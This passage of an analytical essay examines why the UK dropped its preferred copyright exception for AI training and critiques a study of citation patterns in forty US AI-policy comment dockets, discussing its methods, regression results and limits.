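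That left the existing law in place. In 2024 ministers had written that the "status quo cannot continue" and that waiting for court cases might never provide certainty. They now proposed to gather evidence and watch the courts. They had also warned that option 1 would probably make the UK much less competitive, but in 2026 they acknowledged having "limited and uncertain evidence" of copyright's effect on AI.

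Rightsholders did not get everything they wanted either. More than 90% of online respondents agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material, but the government proposed only to develop best practice with industry. It would also consider an exception for research, one of the compromises it had left off its list. Universities, life sciences companies and an AI developer had suggested versions of this.

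The government kept another of its 2024 preferences. British law protects some works that a computer generates without a human author. The government had said it would remove this protection unless the consultation produced evidence of its value. Most respondents to that question favoured removal, and the government now proposes it. The government therefore kept a stated preference that respondents supported, but not one that an industry fought. At the end of August 2026, the consultation page showed no update since the March report.

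### Why the preferred option fell

Large companies and trade bodies, including Sony Music Entertainment, the Motion Picture Association and the Financial Times, helped photographers and freelance writers defeat option 3. In the NTIA's 2023 consultation, nearly 600 individuals had objected to unlicensed training but did not obtain a recommendation. British artists had similar complaints, but they had allies with lawyers and lobbyists, in industries that ministers valued at £124.8 billion a year. The British case is therefore weak evidence that individuals can overturn a government's framing on their own.

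The questionnaire also helped opponents of the government's plan. It stated which option ministers preferred, which gave campaigners a specific proposal to attack, and the answers to question 2 let newspapers report the opposition as a percentage. None of NTIA's questions could have produced such a figure on copyright. Famous musicians brought publicity, and the Lords could delay a bill the government needed. It is impossible to say which of these mattered most, but only Parliament could force ministers to produce a report.

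Option 3, the compromise ministers had chosen, also had few determined defenders. The creative industries opposed it, and much of the AI industry considered it inadequate. Google supported a modified version, but several other developers predicted that so many rightsholders would opt out that the exception would achieve little. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, thought only option 2 would keep Britain competitive.

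Developers can argue that the count measured who mobilised, not the balance of interests. If an exception would bring a small benefit to millions of people who never heard of the consultation, 3% support is weak evidence of whether it is a good policy. Developers responded before the result was known, so they made only the economic part of this case. OpenAI said companies needed legal certainty before investing billions of pounds, and the Startup Coalition said developers would train on British material anyway, leaving Britain without "the economic upside". The government supplied the rest in December 2025, when DSIT and DCMS wrote that the distribution of preferences "partly reflects" the large response from creators. Most technology respondents had favoured option 2 or 3.

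This is a sound objection to treating the responses as a vote, but it does not show that the exception would have served the country better. That depends on how much investment the exception would attract and how much licensing income it would cost, which the government concluded it did not know. Developers could also make their case in their meetings with ministers.

The victory may also change less than either side implied. Large AI companies told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the US. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court found that an image model trained abroad was not an infringing copy, because there was no evidence that it contained any of the works. That ruling is under appeal. If it stands, the law that British rightsholders fought to keep will not apply to much of the training they object to.

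## Which commenters bring evidence: a study of forty US dockets

Tran and colleagues checked whether firms' comments contained more evidence than other people's in forty US dockets on AI. At the same length, comments from businesses cited fewer sources than comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies or trade associations. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if firms gained influence by giving officials more material than anyone else can match.

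### From 13,698 comments to 2,664

The researchers searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "open weight model" and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each had to have led to a government response, so the study leaves out consultations that officials ignored.

The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, reasoning that such comments rarely contain much substance. They also removed appendices, unreadable files and mass comment campaigns, in which one group organises many nearly identical comments. That left 2,664 comments.

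The evidence may be narrower than "forty dockets" suggests. One analysis in the appendix includes all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 dockets, so the other 14 may have had no comments left after the cuts. The Copyright Office's inquiry and the White House's call for comments on its AI Action Plan each drew more than 10,000 comments, so the study's total of 13,698 can't include every comment from both. The researchers downloaded comments from NITRD, the federal site that published the Action Plan responses, so the Copyright Office's comments are probably missing. If so, the study mostly leaves out the consultation in which publishers and AI developers opposed each other most directly.

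A language model then extracted citations from the remaining comments. To check its accuracy, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations they marked, depending on the type of citation, and about four in five of the citations it returned were correct. These errors would distort the comparison only if the model made them more often for some kinds of commenter than for others.

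The researchers sorted 26,540 citations by type. They used rules based on features such as the web address, and a second model for citations the rules couldn't classify. Websites made up 54%, research articles 20%, government documents 19% and legal sources 6%.

### Citations at equal length

Longer comments cite more sources, so a simple average would partly measure comment length. Tran and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one thing varies with another while holding other factors constant, to compare commenters at the same comment length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once.

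The regression predicts about 4.0 citations for a business comment of typical length. It multiplies that figure by a different factor for each other group. The factor for universities is 2.40, so it predicts about 9.6 citations for a university comment of the same length.

| Commenter | Multiplier (95% interval) | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 (1.74 to 3.32) | 9.6 |
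| Civil society group | 2.32 (1.83 to 2.95) | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 (1.29 to 3.59) | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 (1.33 to 2.08) | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.79) | 2.5 |

The top four groups are too close together to rank with confidence, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did.

Holding length constant is a limitation, however, because the theory of information capture is largely about volume. In the regression, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4 (assuming the usual natural logarithms). A business comment twice the typical length would therefore contain about as many citations as a university comment of typical length. The regression measures how densely people cite, so a firm that overwhelms officials with material could still score low.

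Another count in the paper, which doesn't adjust for length, partly answers this objection. Businesses sent more comments than any other group (709), but they cited 748 works of research, compared with 1,146 for universities and 1,302 for civil society groups. Adding the trade associations' 443 brings the business side to 1,191, still below civil society, so for research articles, at least, businesses did not supply the most even in total.

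The docket made little difference to how many sources people cited. Individual commenters varied far more than dockets did, which suggests that citing is mostly a habit of the writer and not a response to the questions. This finding covers only the number of sources, so the questions could still have determined what the sources were about.

### Law from the associations, websites from the firms

The groups also cited different kinds of evidence. Business comments of typical length cited about one research article for every four comments, while university comments cited about two each, or 7.84 times as many. Government bodies cited government documents at 3.33 times the business rate. Civil society groups cited every kind of evidence at between 2.04 and 3.47 times the business rate. These ratios come from the paper's text and agree with the regression in its appendix. A chart in the paper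 gives slightly different ratios, such as 8.16 for universities, but the same ranking.

Trade associations cited research about as often as businesses did, but in the appendix regression they cited legal sources about three times as often and government documents about twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their experience and leave the law to their associations.

If that is right, the low figure for businesses understates how much evidence industry as a whole supplies. A software company may send four pages about its product because it knows its association is sending twenty about the statute. The categories also combine industries with opposing interests. A record label and an AI developer both count as businesses, so the study can't show which brought more evidence.

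### Citing one's own work

Firms might also gain an advantage by supplying evidence they produced themselves. Tran and colleagues expected businesses to do this more than others because they understood a study of the food industry, *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* (Lauber, McGee and Gilmore, 2021), to have found it. But that study did not compare the industry with other commenters, so the expectation had less support than they thought.

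The 2026 data did not support it. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, a share that did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (about 55%), an average of 55 each. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations.

Of the research works that businesses cited, 15.6% were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. These figures, from Tran and colleagues, contradict the claim in their paper's discussion that business commenters "most often refer to their own research". Preprints, papers released before peer review, did make up a larger share of the own work that businesses cited, at 64% compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 works, 75 of them preprints, and the researchers present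 the finding as something to study further.

The definition of self-citation is also narrow. An academic paper counts only if one of its authors shares the commenter's affiliation. If an AI company pays for a university study and then cites it, the study does not count as the company's own. A member company's paper also does not count when its trade association cites it, which may help explain why associations cited their own research only 1.6% of the time. Lauber and colleagues checked funding as well as authorship. They found that the industry had funded 13 of the 39 pieces of evidence that food and drink associations cited to the World Health Organization, and had other links to 13 more.

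### Brokers, advocates and capture

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments "alone" are a means of information capture, but they also think industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They think the risk comes from the few organisations that repeatedly cite themselves, whatever their sector.

The study borrows the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an "issue advocate", who narrows the choices before a policymaker, and an "honest broker", who widens them. It treats businesses as issue advocates because they cite few sources, mostly websites, and civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source.

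The second label doesn't follow from the evidence. A campaign group could cite a statute, three news articles and ten papers that all support the same ban. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't record which options a comment endorses or why the writer cited a source. Without that information, a varied list of references shows effort and perhaps skill, but it doesn't show that the commenter is neutral.

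The study's main conclusion, that businesses "do not supply more technical information", is better supported, but it covers less than it seems to. The study measured this by counting citations, and a company's most useful technical information may have none. For example, developers supplied some of the estimates NTIA received in 2024 of how fast open models catch up with closed ones. Officials can look up published papers themselves, but a developer's account of its own systems is harder to get elsewhere and harder to check.

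Firms can also gain an advantage by supplying less information. When experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described how companies manage information, most of their examples involved withholding it. These included OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies' silence about the contents of their training data. A low citation count could therefore mean that a firm has no information strategy or that its strategy is to say little.

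Most of these dockets were also poorly suited to studying the kind of overload Wagner described, because an agency that only requests information has no duty to respond to the comments it receives.

### The comments that were too short

The study's two-page minimum removed 8,327 comments from individuals, about 80% of all the comments it excluded. The individuals who remain are unusual in having written at length, and even they cited less than businesses did.

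Short comments can still inform officials. Imbue found that some of the comments individuals sent NTIA in 2023 were flippant, but described most as "genuine and often specific worries". An illustrator who writes one paragraph about losing a client to an image generator cites nothing, but she reports a fact that may not yet appear in any research article.

Removing duplicates has a similar effect. Tran and colleagues print two near-identical letters as an example, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small animation business. Both object to OpenAI and Google asking for special exceptions to copyright law. Leaving out such letters makes sense in a study of citations, since a thousand copies contain no more sources than one, but the copies do show that people cared enough to send them.

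One possible reason officials sidelined individuals' concerns about copyright and jobs is that the comments contained nothing they could use. The low rate at which individuals cited sources supports this only weakly, because an agency can notice that hundreds of people have raised the same objection even if they cite no sources.

### Citations and influence

The study does not show what officials did with the evidence. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that many of the dockets have not led to regulation against which they could measure influence.

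Research on other subjects suggests that commenters who cite less evidence do not necessarily have less influence. *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Desmarais, Hird and Costa, 2019) compared the text of comments on one major Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule with the research in the agency's analysis of the rule's effects. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on which research the agency changed. The study covered only one rule, and a binding one, but its method comes closer to measuring influence than counting references does.

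Companies can also deliver evidence in person. *Corporate political activity in the context of unhealthy food advertising restrictions*, a study of a proposed ban on junk food advertising across London's transport network, found that 16 of 27 industry submissions cited no evidence about advertising. Emails suggest, however, that KFC had hired an agency to research young people's eating habits. KFC invited officials to hear the results at its lobbyist's offices. A count of citations in the consultation would have missed this research, and the city government later said it held no copy.

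Comments sometimes change binding rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) assembled 42.3 million comments on US regulations and used language models to match them to the provisions they discussed. Agencies directly adopted wording from 10.8% of the comments matched to a provision they had revised, and from 26% of those matched to a provision new to the final rule. The 26% figure probably overstates the influence of comments in general, because a comment that resembles the final text is more likely to be matched to it.

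In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) started from the rules instead. They extracted 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, from proposed EPA rules and checked which ones the agency later revised. It revised 69% of those that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. But the difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive within any one rulemaking, and most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

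Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises before the agency responds, because groups differ in which rules and obligations they can find, understand and contest. Their evidence on who commented is rough, because they had to infer it from comment titles. Even so, the argument applies more strongly to a request for information, where officials choose the subject as well as the draft. For example, a university sent NTIA forty references in 2023, but they were on auditing, the subject NTIA had chosen.
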